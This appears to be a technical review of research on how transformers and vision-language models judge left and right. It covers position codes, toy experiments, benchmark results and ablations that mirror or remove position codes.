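This formula doesn't depend on where the tokens are in the image. Rösch and Libovický (2023) explain in *Probing the Role of Positional Information in Vision-Language Models* that attention treats its inputs as an unordered set. If a cube and a sphere swapped patches, the weighted sum would stay the same, as would the average in CNN+LSTM.

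Position codes solve this problem. In the simplest design, the network adds a vector *p*<sub>a</sub> for position *a* to the vector *e* for the token's content, so a cube at position 3 becomes *e*<sub>cube</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub>. The network can learn a code for each position during training or compute the codes from coordinates. *Rotary* codes instead rotate each query and key by angles that grow with position, so the score for two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Large vision-language models use learned or rotary codes for image patches, as Cui, Yang and colleagues note.

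A transformer receives each token's position directly through a learned code, while a CNN has to infer location from the image border. Each code gives the position of only one token, so the transformer must still compare the positions of two tokens to judge "left of".

### Learning "left of" from ten pixels

Yamamoto and colleagues (ICML 2026) studied a minimal version of this problem. Each image is a row of ten pixels. Background pixels are 0, and each object is a single pixel whose value, 1 or higher, identifies its kind. An image with one object has a caption such as "17 is in the image", and an image with two objects has a caption such as "17 is on the left of 19".

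The researchers trained one transformer to turn images into vectors and another to turn captions into vectors. Training brought the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart, the method used to train the model CLIP. In the image transformer, an extra token called the *class token* gathers information from the ten pixels, and its final vector represents the image.

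A typical experiment used 20 kinds of object. Fifteen appeared in pairs during training, and the other five appeared only alone. The main test used images with two of those five, so the network had learned each object but had never seen it beside another. It had to rank the correct caption above every other caption in the training and test sets. A network that recognised both objects but guessed their order would score 50%.

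Accuracy rose with the number of kinds of object, but adding more arrangements of each pair had little effect. The networks first learned to recognise single objects in new places, then to order familiar pairs in new arrangements, and finally to order new pairs.

#### One head that prefers the right

To find out how the networks did this, Yamamoto and colleagues reduced each transformer to a single layer of attention. The layer has four *heads*, each of which computes its own attention weights. In one trained network, one head usually gave more weight to the object on the right than to the one on the left, whichever objects they were. The other three favoured the left.

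This preference came mainly from the position codes. The class token's score on an object is a sum of terms, some depending on what the object is and others on where it is. In the head that favoured the right, the position terms rose from left to right across the image.

An idealised example shows how such a gradient can compare two positions. Suppose that a head's score rises by *g* with each pixel to the right and that the object's identity makes no difference. For objects at positions *a* and *b*, the ratio of their attention weights is

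*w*(*b*) / *w*(*a*) = exp(*g* *b*) / exp(*g* *a*) = exp(*g* (*b* − *a*))

If *g* is 0.5 and the objects are at positions 3 and 6, the ratio is exp(1.5), or about 4.5 to 1 in favour of the object on the right. The ratio is the same for objects at 7 and 10 because it depends only on the distance between the objects, even though the codes are absolute.

Excluding the background, the object on the right gets 82% of the weight and the object on the left gets 18%. If 17 is on the left and 19 on the right, the class token receives 0.18 *v*<sub>17</sub> + 0.82 *v*<sub>19</sub>. If they swap places, it receives 0.82 *v*<sub>17</sub> + 0.18 *v*<sub>19</sub>. The weighted sum therefore depends on the objects' order, whereas an ordinary average would be the same in both cases.

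The position of the second object also matters, as it must in a true comparison. If one object stays at 6 while the other moves from 3 to 9, the stationary object's share of the weight falls from 82% to 18%. Its own score stays the same, but softmax divides the weight according to both scores. The half-image rule would give the same answer in both cases.

Real gradients are less regular. Yamamoto and colleagues describe theirs as monotonic, so the score keeps rising but not necessarily by the same amount per pixel. The object on the right would still get more weight at every pair of positions, but the ratio of the two weights could be different for positions 3 and 6 than for positions 7 and 10.

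#### When identity gets in the way

The identity of an object also affects its score, and this can upset the comparison. Let Π be the advantage that position gives the object on the right, and *T* the advantage that 19 has over 17 because of what it is. When 19 is on the right, the right-hand object leads by Π + *T*. When 17 is on the right, it leads by Π − *T*. The head favours the same side both times only if these have the same sign, so

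(Π + *T*)(Π − *T*) = Π² − *T*² > 0, or |Π| > |*T*|

Yamamoto and colleagues derive this condition to explain why new pairs need a strong gradient. Training can adjust *T* only for the pairs it includes, so for a new pair, position has to outweigh whatever difference happens to arise.

With *g* = 0.5 and *T* = 0.8, objects three pixels apart pass because Π is 1.5, while adjacent objects fail because Π is 0.5. When the objects are adjacent, the head gives more weight to 19 whichever side it is on. A network that works this way should therefore make more mistakes on close pairs, much as a network that compares positions imprecisely would.

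The condition may also explain why variety of objects matters more than variety of layouts. With few kinds of object, a network can learn a separate preference for each pair. As the number of pairs grows, a single gradient that works for all of them becomes the easier solution. One network trained on only ten kinds of object did not generalise. The researchers found no gradient in it, and none of its heads consistently favoured one side.

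#### Removing the gradient

The researchers then removed position terms from the attention scores of trained networks and retested the networks on new pairs. The table shows the effect of removing the main term, which combines the class token's content with the object's position code, and of removing all three terms that contained a gradient. In the last two rows, the networks trained on both "left of" and "right of" captions and had to rank both correct captions above all others.

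| Captions | Kinds of object | Intact | Main position term removed | All three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "left of" only | 20 | 82% | 55% | 50% |
| "left of" only | 25 | 89% | 61% | 50% |
| both | 20 | 92% | 64% | 44% |
| both | 25 | 82% | 56% | 40% |

Removing either of the other two terms alone lowered the score by at most two points. The altered networks could usually still identify the objects in the image. For both kinds of caption, 63% to 75% of their errors had the right pair of objects in the wrong order.

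Removing position from the attention scores shows that the networks need it there, but does not rule out the half-image rule, which would also fail without position. The accuracy of the intact networks helps rule it out only in some cases. Of the 45 pairs of positions in a ten-pixel row, 25 are on opposite sides of the middle, and a network using the rule would get those and half of the other 20 right, or 78% in total. A score of 82% on 100 test images is too close to 78% to show whether a network uses the rule.

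A two-dimensional version gives a clearer result. On 4-by-4-pixel images with the objects in different columns, the half-image rule would score 83%, but a network of the same kind scored 98% on new pairs and had similar gradients. Together with the gradient, this higher score is good evidence that these small transformers compare the two positions.

#### Variations and limits

A network with only one head never did much better than 50%. When the researchers cut trained four-head networks down to two heads and trained them further, some pairs of heads did almost as well as all four. In each of those pairs, one head favoured the left and the other the right.

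The result also held with a different position code and a different kind of training. With rotary codes instead of learned ones, the network still generalised to new pairs and its heads still favoured one side. A small transformer that writes captions word by word scored 94% on new pairs and also had a gradient, but a one-layer version did not generalise.

Three objects are harder, because the middle one is to the right of one object and to the left of another. A network trained on at most two objects ranked a correct caption first for about 83% of three-object images, but ranked all three correct captions above the incorrect ones for at most 15%. Training on three objects, with two layers in each transformer, raised these figures to 98% and 82%. Removing the main position term from the first layer reduced the 82% to 28%.

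Part of the difficulty with spatial relations was in the language, as it was for several of the CNNs tested on CLEVR-like tasks. When all captions used "left of", the phrase carried no information, so the text transformer only had to register which object came first. When half of the captions used "right of", a one-layer text transformer failed completely on new pairs, and the network could at best recognise which two objects were present. Adding a second layer to the text transformer solved the problem without any change to the image transformer.

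The study did not hold out a whole region of the image, so the evidence against a memorised table comes from the gradient inside the network, not from its accuracy. Holding out a region might be an unfair test of this mechanism, though, because a network with learned position codes learns each one separately, and nothing makes the code for a position it has never used continue the gradient. Such a network could compare positions wherever it had trained and still fail elsewhere.

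### What boxes alone can do on photographs

Photographs add other relations and far more varied objects. Wen, Jayaraman and Gao (2024), in *Can Transformers Capture Spatial Relations Between Objects?*, had networks judge whether a given relation, such as "behind", held between two objects in an image, each marked by a *bounding box* (a rectangle around the object). One set of images, Rel3D, is computer-generated. The other, SpatialSense+, contains 4,418 photographs that the researchers relabeled using strict definitions. For example, a boy standing in snow does not count as "in" the snow, because the snow does not enclose him.

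Their simplest baseline was a small network that received only the corners of the two boxes and the relation, not the image. Two earlier studies had found that no existing method could beat such a baseline, and Wen and colleagues found much the same. On SpatialSense+, the baseline averaged 77.6% across the relations, while six earlier methods that used the image scored between 69.7% and 77.1%. One of the six did slightly better than the baseline on Rel3D, but none beat it on both datasets. The baseline did worse when it was also given the objects' identities.

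The baseline receives both boxes, so it can compare them. Its success shows that a network with the coordinates of both objects needs little else to judge left and right, but it is not evidence for the half-image rule. The study does not include a baseline that receives only the subject's box, which would be needed to test how well the subject's absolute position alone predicts left and right in these photographs.

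The earlier methods used a CNN to extract features for each object and passed them to a classifier, often along with the coordinates of the objects' bounding boxes. To check whether these methods used the image, Wen and colleagues replaced it with a random one and kept the boxes. Two of the methods that received box coordinates changed only 2.3% and 7.0% of their answers. They had learned a different kind of shortcut, answering most questions from the coordinates and making little use of the image.

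The researchers' own network, RelatiViT, takes images rather than numerical coordinates. Its input is the whole image and two masked copies, one showing only the subject and the other only the reference object. It cuts all three into patches and feeds them to a transformer as one sequence. In every layer, patches of the subject can draw information from patches of the reference object and from the scene around them. RelatiViT scored 80.0% on SpatialSense+ and 80.1% on Rel3D, where the box baseline scored 74.4%.

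The gain on photographs came mostly from relations other than left and right:

| Relation in SpatialSense+ | Boxes only | RelatiViT |
|---|---|---|
| to the left of | 91.6% | 92.4% |
| to the right of | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| in front of | 71.0% | 79.8% |
| behind | 71.3% | 78.1% |
| in | 71.0% | 75.4% |
| above | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| next to | 65.8% | 64.5% |

Depth and containment depend on what is in the picture, so it makes sense that pixels helped with them. For left and right, RelatiViT at most recovered from the masked copies the same information the baseline received as numbers.

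Wen and colleagues attribute the improvement to attention. As evidence, they report that adding coordinates to three of the CNN-based networks barely changed their scores. When they stopped the subject's patches and the reference object's patches from attending to each other, RelatiViT's accuracy fell by 3.7 points on SpatialSense+ but by less than one point on Rel3D. The final classifier could still compare the two objects, so these small drops do not mean that the network processed them separately. When a random image replaced the real one, RelatiViT changed 29.5% of its answers. This was far more than the earlier methods changed, but about 70% of its answers stayed the same.

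The input to all these networks specifies which two objects to compare, which removes the step that caused much of the trouble on CLEVR. The study also tested general vision-language models of the time. GPT-4V, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 68.3% on SpatialSense+, well below the box baseline, even though its prompt included the coordinates of both boxes.

### Coordinates that a model does not connect to words

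Rösch and Libovický asked whether a vision-language transformer uses the coordinates it receives. They studied LXMERT, a leading 2019 model for answering questions about photographs. An object detector finds 36 objects in the photograph. LXMERT then combines a vector describing each object's appearance with a vector computed from the corners of its bounding box, so the box serves as the position code. The researchers trained versions of the model with different position information, including one with none.

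They first trained probes to predict nine relations between each pair of objects from the model's output, such as whether one object's centre is further left than the other's. For that relation, the probe was right 94.3% of the time when the model had received the boxes and 65.0% when it had received no positions. Information about both positions had therefore passed through the whole transformer. Across all nine relations, accuracy was 88.7% with boxes and 80.0% without positions. The researchers suspect that much of the accuracy without positions comes from the objects' appearance, since sky is usually at the top of a photograph and shoes at the bottom.

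The second test used LXMERT, which had learned to judge whether a caption matches an image. It rejected 96.8% of captions taken from other images. The researchers then replaced one spatial word in the correct caption with its opposite. For example, a caption that described a computer screen glowing in the background now placed it in the foreground. The model rejected only 1.7% of these altered captions.

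LXMERT's training rarely required it to learn the difference. The mismatched captions came from other images, so the model could usually detect a mismatch from the objects alone. Words such as "left", "right" and "beside" appeared in only about 3% of the captions in its two main caption collections.

Rösch and Libovický retrained the model to also predict the relations between objects, and they reversed the spatial word in half of the training captions that had one. The retrained model rejected 79.3% of the altered captions in the test. This is a large improvement, but the test contained only wrong captions, so a model that rejected most captions with a spatial word would also score well. The study does not report how often the retrained model rejected correct captions with spatial words.

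The retraining did not help LXMERT answer questions about photographs. Its accuracy on the GQA dataset was 59.0% before and 58.7% after. Position made little difference to the overall score. The original model scored 58.1% without position information and 59.4% with only the centre of each object. The gap was wider on questions containing words such as "left" and "right", where the scores were 65.7% and 69.6%. The researchers point out that the detector often misses the objects a question is about, so the model cannot compare their positions.

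## Do vision-language models compare the two objects they are asked about?

Vision-language models (VLMs) take an image and text as input, and either answer in text or score how well the two match. The best recent ones very probably use both objects when they answer left-right questions. In a 2026 study of ten open models, five made no mistakes on drawings that include rows of three shapes, where the half-image rule has to fail on some questions. The evidence from photographs is more mixed, partly because one well-known test keeps the same object in the centre of the picture. Many models from 2023 could not tell left from right at all.

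### Models that scored at chance

*What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) presents the What'sUp benchmark, which consists of 820 photographs of pairs of household objects. In subset A, a small object is on, under, left of or right of a table, chair or armchair. In subset B, one object is in front of, behind, left of or right of another on a black tabletop. The model must choose among four captions that differ only in the preposition, so guessing scores 25%. Eighteen models scored between 24.1% and 47.8%, while people scored 100%.

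Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque (2023) tested only left and right in *What's left can't be right*. They gave each model a photograph, a correct caption and a caption with the two objects swapped. They report that six models, including CLIP and BLIP, scored between 49% and 52%, where guessing scores 50%. Larger models did no better. Across four sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, ImageNet classification accuracy rose from 62.9% to 78.0%, but left-right accuracy stayed between 50.0% and 50.5%.

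These scores are too low for the models to have been using the half-image rule, which would score above 50% unless both objects in every pair were on the same side of the image. The models therefore had not learned even this shortcut, and had hardly connected the words "left" and "right" with places in the image.

Both studies attribute much of the problem to the training data. CLIP learns to match images and captions within a large batch, and a batch seldom contains two captions that differ only in direction. Hoehing and colleagues point out that a model can find the image for "a tiger on the left side" without using "left" if the batch has only one tiger. Kamath and colleagues found common spatial prepositions in only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, a large collection of images and captions from the web. Some captions use "left" from the point of view of a person in the picture.

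Kamath and colleagues tried to fix this by adding captions with the preposition reversed. CLIP learned to narrow the choice to the correct caption and its opposite, but could not consistently learn which was right. Hoehing and colleagues also added pairs of images in which the same two objects swap places, and always put both images and their captions in the same batch. This improved CLIP's left-right accuracy on real photographs. Yamamoto and colleagues' small transformers also learned "left of" with CLIP's training method, so the method itself does not prevent a model from learning the relation.

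### Ten newer models

Song and colleagues tested ten open VLMs that generate their answers with a language model. They used What'sUp and their own drawings of two or three coloured shapes, and applied location swaps and role reversals. The paired columns in the table give the share of pairs for which both answers were right.

| Model | Drawings: single questions | Drawings: role reversal | Drawings: location swap | What'sUp: single questions | What'sUp: role reversal | What'sUp: location swap |
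|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.7% | 92.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.3% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.6% | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.5% | 72.9% | 70.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 98.4% | 96.7% | 88.9% | 81.0% | 78.3% |
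| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 97.9% | 95.7% | 95.9% | 88.9% | 83.5% | 77.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 96.3% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 89.2% | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92.6% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 85.4% | 75.2% | 72.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 90.8% | 81.6% | 80.5% | 89.0% | 83.1% | 76.5% |

Pixtral was perfect on the drawings but had the lowest scores of all on the photographs.

The paired scores are lower than the single ones for every model that made mistakes, but this would happen even if the errors were scattered at random. A model's paired score would then be the square of its accuracy. For LLaVA-1.6-Mistral on What'sUp, that is 0.8885², or 79%, close to the actual 81% and 78%. The paired scores of all ten models on the photographs are within five points of the square of their accuracy.

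In all ten models, though, most failed role reversals on What'sUp had exactly one right answer. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral's scores imply that it got exactly one answer right in 15.6% of the pairs and both wrong in 3.3%. With two options, one right answer normally means that the model gave the same answer whichever object was the subject. Cui, Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in most of the errors they analysed. The half-image rule would produce this pattern for objects on the same side, but so would random errors or a preference for one word.

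Song and colleagues also replaced the image with a written description of the scene, and gave the same descriptions to the text-only language models from which the VLMs were built. InternVL3.5-8B answered 100% of questions about the drawings correctly with the image and 94.7% with the description. Its original language model scored 85.8% overall, but only 72.3% on role reversals. Part of the difficulty is therefore keeping track of the roles in a sentence. The text-only models that nearly always gave the same answer were versions of Vicuna, from which four of the LLaVA models were built.

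### The role direction

To find out how the models keep track of the roles, Song and colleagues examined three of them from the inside. Let *h*<sub>subject</sub> be the vector that one layer of the language model computes at an object's name when the question asks where that object is, and *h*<sub>reference</sub> the vector for the same object when it is the reference object. The *role direction* is the average difference over many objects:

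*d* = average of (*h*<sub>subject</sub> − *h*<sub>reference</sub>)

The subject comes first in ordinary questions, so this difference could just reflect word order. The researchers therefore averaged it over two wordings that name the objects in opposite orders, such as "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" and "Relative to the green triangle, is the blue square on the left or right?" The differences for new objects pointed in much the same direction as this average.

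The researchers then changed the vectors while the model was answering. Subtracting *d* at the subject's name and adding it at the reference object's name weakened the model's preference for the correct answer. Random changes of the same size weakened it less, and the difference was greatest in early and middle layers.

*Steering* instead makes the roles more distinct, by adding a multiple of *d* at the subject's name and subtracting it at the reference object's name. The researchers used only drawings to estimate *d* and choose the layer and strength. They then used the same settings on What'sUp and on COCO-Spatial and GQA-Spatial, two sets of ordinary photographs that Kamath and colleagues had assembled. The table shows the share of role reversals with both answers right, before and after steering.

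| Model, with images | What'sUp subset A | COCO-Spatial | GQA-Spatial, left and right only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 70.6% → 73.9% | 87.7% → 91.1% | 90.9% → 93.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 96.1% → 96.6% | 93.9% → 94.8% | 97.7% → 97.7% |
| Pixtral-12B | 69.1% → 72.3% | 81.4% → 83.6% | 92.8% → 93.9% |

Steering helped little with images, fixing about a tenth of the failed pairs on What'sUp for LLaVA and Pixtral. It helped more with text, raising the score of InternVL's original language model from 48.3% to 66.1% on the left-right questions of GQA-Spatial. A weak representation of which object is the subject therefore explains some of the errors, but apparently not most of those made with images.

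*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) instead steers attention heads, and reports that about 1% of the heads in a VLM's language model drive its left-right and above-below answers. It also warns that steering can raise accuracy by strengthening a bias in the language model. Such a bias is unlikely to explain the gains that Song and colleagues report on role reversals, because a preference for one word would not improve paired scores.

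The role direction does not show that a model compares two positions, because a model using the half-image rule would also need to identify which object is the subject. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the locations that a model had stored for the two objects, and its answers often reversed. This does not show a comparison either, because the swap changes the subject's stored location, and a model that ignored the reference object could also have changed its answer.

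### Which scenes can expose the half-image rule?

The table shows how often the rule would get both answers right on left-right questions, for either a location swap or a role reversal.

| Layout | Both answers right under the half-image rule |
|---|---|
| Two objects on opposite sides | 100% |
| Three objects in a row, one in the middle | 67% |
| One object at the centre, one at the side (What'sUp subset A) | about 50% |
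| Two objects on the same side, neither crossing the midline | 0% |

Song and colleagues placed all shapes at fixed points on a 3 by 3 grid, but do not say which points they used in the drawings with only two shapes. Those two shapes may always be on opposite sides, where the rule never fails.

Drawings with three shapes do show whether a model follows the rule, because the shapes always form a full row or column. In a row, a model that ignores the reference object has to guess when the subject is in the middle. It can pass the test for the two outer shapes and, on average, for one of the two pairs that include the middle shape, which gives a score of 67%. The five models with perfect scores must have used the reference object as well. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral was also well above 67%, with 96.1% on role reversals in a separate set of three-shape drawings.

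Two of the weaker models are harder to judge. Half of the test questions were about two shapes and half were about three. If the two shapes were always on opposite sides and the pairs in the rows were equally common, the half-image rule would score 92% on single questions and 83% on both paired tests. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 92.6% on single questions and 85.9% and 83.6% on the paired tests, and LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B scored 90.8%, 81.6% and 80.5%. The match may be a coincidence, but these totals don't rule out the half-image rule for either model.

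The drawings also cannot rule out that the models use a memorised table of positions. A row of three has only six ordered pairs of places, so the table could be very small. But the models did not learn to answer questions from these drawings, so they would have had to learn the table from other images.

In subset A of What'sUp, the furniture stays near the centre of the image, so the half-image rule works for questions about the small object but not for questions about the furniture. The small object is the subject in the original captions. Song and colleagues asked about both objects, which made their test much harder than the original.

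InternVL3.5-8B passed 96.1% of the role reversals on subset A and 94.2% of the location swaps. If half of these questions were about left and right, and all the failures were among them, the model would still have passed about 92% and 88% of the left-right tests, compared with 50% for the half-image rule. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and Pixtral passed between 66% and 71% of the tests on subset A. With the same even split, a model that used the rule for left and right and was perfect on the vertical questions would have passed 75%, so these two models could be using the rule.

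The results on GQA-Spatial count against this rule. Without steering, LLaVA passed 90.9% of the left-right reversals and Pixtral 92.8%, so the rule could explain their results only if fewer than one pair of objects in ten were in the same half of the image. For InternVL, which passed 97.7%, fewer than one pair in forty could be. Song and colleagues do not report where the objects were, but so few same-half pairs would be unusual in a collection of photographs. All three models therefore probably use both objects much of the time, although LLaVA and Pixtral may use a shortcut in some scenes.

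### The latest models

Open models now do well on ordinary left-right questions. Cui, Yang and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-8B both scored 93.2% on the left-right questions in CV-Bench, a set of questions about photographs. Qwen3-VL-4B also scored 99.0% on those in What'sUp, but that score is less informative because the furniture stays in the centre.

Left-right scores for the leading closed models are scarce, and the available tests differ too much for a ranking:

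| Test | Model | What the test covers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialChain | Claude 4.6 | "left of" | 76% |
| SpatialChain | Claude 4.6 | "right of" | 83% |
| Ropedia Xperience 2 | GPT-6 Astra | relative position | 92.8% |
| Ropedia Xperience 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | relative position | 91.6% |
| Ropedia Xperience 2 | GPT-5 | relative position | 90.4% |

*SpatialChain* (2026) has over 300 examples for each direction, but it favours complex examples, so its scores probably understate how well Claude 4.6 handles a simple question about two objects. The scores in *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) correspond to 77, 76 and 75 correct answers out of 83, so each model is one question apart from the next. "Relative position" may also include relations other than left and right.

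In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only on which of two overlapping shapes is in front. For left and right, Zhang tested seven open models on photographs and their mirror images. When the models answered directly, their answers mostly followed the image, with an average effect of 69.6 points on a scale where 100 means that every answer follows it. When Zhang showed them the mirror image with the reasoning they had written about the original photograph, leaving out its conclusion, the effect fell to 3.4 points. Once these models had described the relation in words, they hardly used the image again, so a mistake in the description would usually carry over to the answer.

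*CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether closed models compare objects. It includes 100 scenes made with CLEVR's rendering software. A model receives an image of each scene from one viewpoint and has to identify which of left, right, front and behind apply to pairs of objects, both from that viewpoint and from others not shown. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 score of 94.2% over all viewpoints when it received one image at a time, and GPT-5.2 scored 80.3%. F1 penalizes both missing and wrong directions.

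The researchers also checked whether any single arrangement of the objects could make all of a model's answers about a scene true. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers passed this check in 97 of the 100 scenes. A model following the half-image rule would often fail, because the questions about a typical scene include several pairs in both orders, and if both objects are in the left half, the rule places each to the left of the other. Gemini's result is therefore good evidence that it uses both objects. GPT-5.2 passed in 63 scenes and the other three models in fewer than ten, but their contradictions may come from the imagined viewpoints, so they do not show that these models followed the rule.

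No published results for open or closed models have turned up that report accuracy on same-half pairs separately from opposite-side pairs. Even with only one object in the scene, position can affect accuracy. *CIVET* (2025) placed a single object in each cell of a 9 by 9 grid in turn and found that accuracy varied considerably from cell to cell. A lower score on same-half pairs would therefore be evidence of the half-image rule only if the models could recognise each object equally well in both sets of scenes.

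## How do vision-language models represent where objects are?

Vision-language models get most of their information about left and right from the position codes in the vision encoder, the part that processes the image. When researchers mirrored those codes without changing the image, three models answered between 84% and 93% of left-right questions as if the image had been mirrored. The language model also marks position on the word for each object, and editing that marker can change the answer. Some evidence suggests that models compare two stored positions, but one small model reacted much as the half-image rule predicts.

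### From patches to words

A VLM cuts the image into small square patches. The vision encoder, a transformer, turns each patch into a vector and passes information between these vectors through a series of layers, or *blocks*. A connecting network then converts the resulting vectors into image tokens, and some models first merge each 2 by 2 group of patches. The language model receives these tokens row by row, before the words of the question.

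Cui, Yang and colleagues list three ways that information about left and right can reach the answer. The first is the content of the patches, such as lettering that runs the wrong way in a mirror image. The second is the encoder's position code. The third is the language model's own position code for each image token, together with the order in which the tokens arrive. Flipping an image changes all three at once, so it cannot show which of them matters.

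Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder applies rotary position embeddings for each patch's row and column in every block. InternVL3's encoder adds a learned position embedding once, before the first block, and Qwen3-VL's encoder does both.

### Removing the codes

In *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed or shuffled position codes in trained models and retested the models. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on subset A of What'sUp, which contains photographs of a small object and a piece of furniture. "Removed" means the researchers set the code to zero for every token.

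| Position codes | Left | Right | On | Under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 43.7% | 91.3% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Encoder's column code removed | 1.0% | 1.0% | 35.9% | 54.4% |
| Encoder's row code removed | 46.6% | 78.6% | 32.0% | 29.1% |
| Language model's row and column codes removed | 60.2% | 89.3% | 99.0% | 80.6% |

Without the encoder's column code, the model answered almost no left-right questions correctly. Removing the language model's row and column codes improved its score on "left" and had little effect on the others. Removing every position code from the language model reduced all four scores to zero, but this also removed the code for word order, without which the model cannot read the question.

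In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, shuffling the encoder's column codes lowered accuracy to just under 50% for "left" and "right", while accuracy was 92% for "on" and 84% for "under". The column code therefore matters mostly for horizontal relations in this model too.

The 1% scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B was not choosing at random. Zhang and colleagues do not report which answers it gave. Their experiment shows that the model relies on the code, but a damaged code could produce wrong answers in many ways.

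### Mirroring the codes

Cui, Yang and colleagues tested whether changing the code alone makes the model give the answer for the opposite layout. In an image with *W* columns of patches, numbered from 0, they gave each patch in column *w* the code for column *W* − 1 − *w* and left the pixels unchanged. With 36 columns, a patch in column 5 got the code for column 30. They then compared the model's answer with its answer when they flipped the image itself.

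The table covers the 383 left-right questions in CV-Bench. The last two columns include only questions that the model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image.

| Model | Accuracy, unedited | Agrees with flipped-image answer, unedited | Agrees with flipped-image answer, encoder code mirrored | Answers changed by mirroring encoder code | Answers changed by mirroring language-model code |
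|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.1% | 8.6% | 93.2% | 95.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.2% | 6.3% | 89.6% | 93.9% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 72.1% | 19.8% | 84.3% | 88.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73.1% | 46.0% | 87.5% | 83.3% | 0.5% |

The researchers base their main conclusion on the first three models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B is biased toward "left", which it answers to 71% of the questions, and some of its answers changed to "left" because of this bias.

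A large effect was to be expected because, apart from the position code, an encoder processes a patch in nearly the same way wherever it lies. Mirroring the code is therefore close to moving every patch to the other side of the image. The experiment still shows how little the remaining differences matter. In the opposite test, the researchers flipped the pixels and mirrored the codes back. The answer moved away from the flipped-image answer on 84.1% of the questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 91.4% for Qwen3-VL-4B, so it depended mostly on the codes rather than the mirrored content.

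With two options, any changed answer counts as a change to the opposite side, even if the edit only confused the model. What'sUp has four options, so a confused model could also choose "on" or "under". When the researchers mirrored the encoder's code in four models, between 72% and 95% of each model's correct left-right answers on What'sUp changed to the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another 28% changed to "on" or "under", so the edit also did some damage. The edit made the two Qwen2.5-VL models 16 to 18 points worse at counting objects. When they had to read a single printed word, they got none right, but about a third of their attempts began with the word's last letters in reverse.

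#### The language model's positions

Mirroring positions in the language model had its largest effect, 2.8%, in InternVL3-2B with its default tiling of large images. This test is weak for Qwen2.5-VL because the language model's column code barely varies across an image, so mirroring it rotated the vectors by at most 0.0062 radians. In InternVL3-2B, the same edit rotated them by 0.32 radians on average and still had almost no effect. Reversing the order of the tokens within each row changed at most 2.9% of left-right answers in the models tested.

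When Cui, Yang and colleagues removed the encoder's column code, left-right accuracy fell to between 48.0% and 50.1% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B, while up-down accuracy changed by at most 5.6 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B still answered a few questions correctly for both the original and the flipped image. Reversing the token order and the language model's codes together changed about 30% of those answers, so the language model may have a weak signal of its own.

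#### The blocks that matter

Qwen2.5-VL's encoder has 32 blocks. A patch can draw information only from its own window of the image in 28 of them, and from the whole image in the other four. In the 7B model, mirroring the code in those four blocks changed 95.4% of the correct left-right answers, as many as mirroring it in all 32 did. Mirroring it in the 28 windowed blocks changed 6.7%, and mirroring it in the last block alone, which is one of the four, changed 72.5%.

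We would expect this if telling left from right depends on exchanging information between distant parts of the image. But the last block could also be writing each object's absolute position into the vectors that the language model receives, so this does not show that the encoder compares the two objects.

### Order, or half of the image?

Mirroring the code, like mirroring the image, changes both the objects' order and the half the subject is in, so it cannot show whether a model compares the objects' positions or follows the half-image rule. Cui, Yang and colleagues state that they did not separate order from half, but their control experiments partly do so by also rearranging the columns in ways that affect the two differently.

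One control shifted the grid by half its width, which moved every subject to the other half but reversed the order of a pair only when its two objects were on opposite sides. This shift changed between 77.6% and 84.0% of the correct left-right answers. The other control shuffled the columns at random in three different ways. After the main experiments, the researchers located both objects in 57% to 63% of the questions and compared rearrangements that reversed the objects' order with those that kept it.

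The first two rows of the table give the share of answers that should change under each strategy if the edit does no other damage. The shares for the random shuffles are based on the assumption that objects can land anywhere. Under that assumption, a subject that lands to the right of the reference object is in the right half 75% of the time.

| | Random, order kept | Random, order reversed | Half-grid shift, order kept | Half-grid shift, order reversed |
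|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-image rule | 25% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| True comparison | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31% | 62% | about 43% | about 89% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 17% | 45% | about 40% | about 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42% | 61% | about 64% | about 90% |
| InternVL3-2B | 44% | 70% | 97% | 83% |

The paper gives both rates for the half-grid shift only for InternVL3-2B. For the other models, the "about" figures are estimates from the differences and pooled rates it reports, assuming that random shuffles reversed the order about half the time.

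The random shuffles do not settle the question. Shuffles that reversed the objects' order changed answers 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points more often than shuffles that kept it, which Cui, Yang and colleagues take as a sign that answers tend to follow that order. But the half-image rule alone would produce a gap of 50 points. Shuffling the code also breaks up the image, which moves both rates towards the rate set by whatever the model answers when it can't interpret the image.

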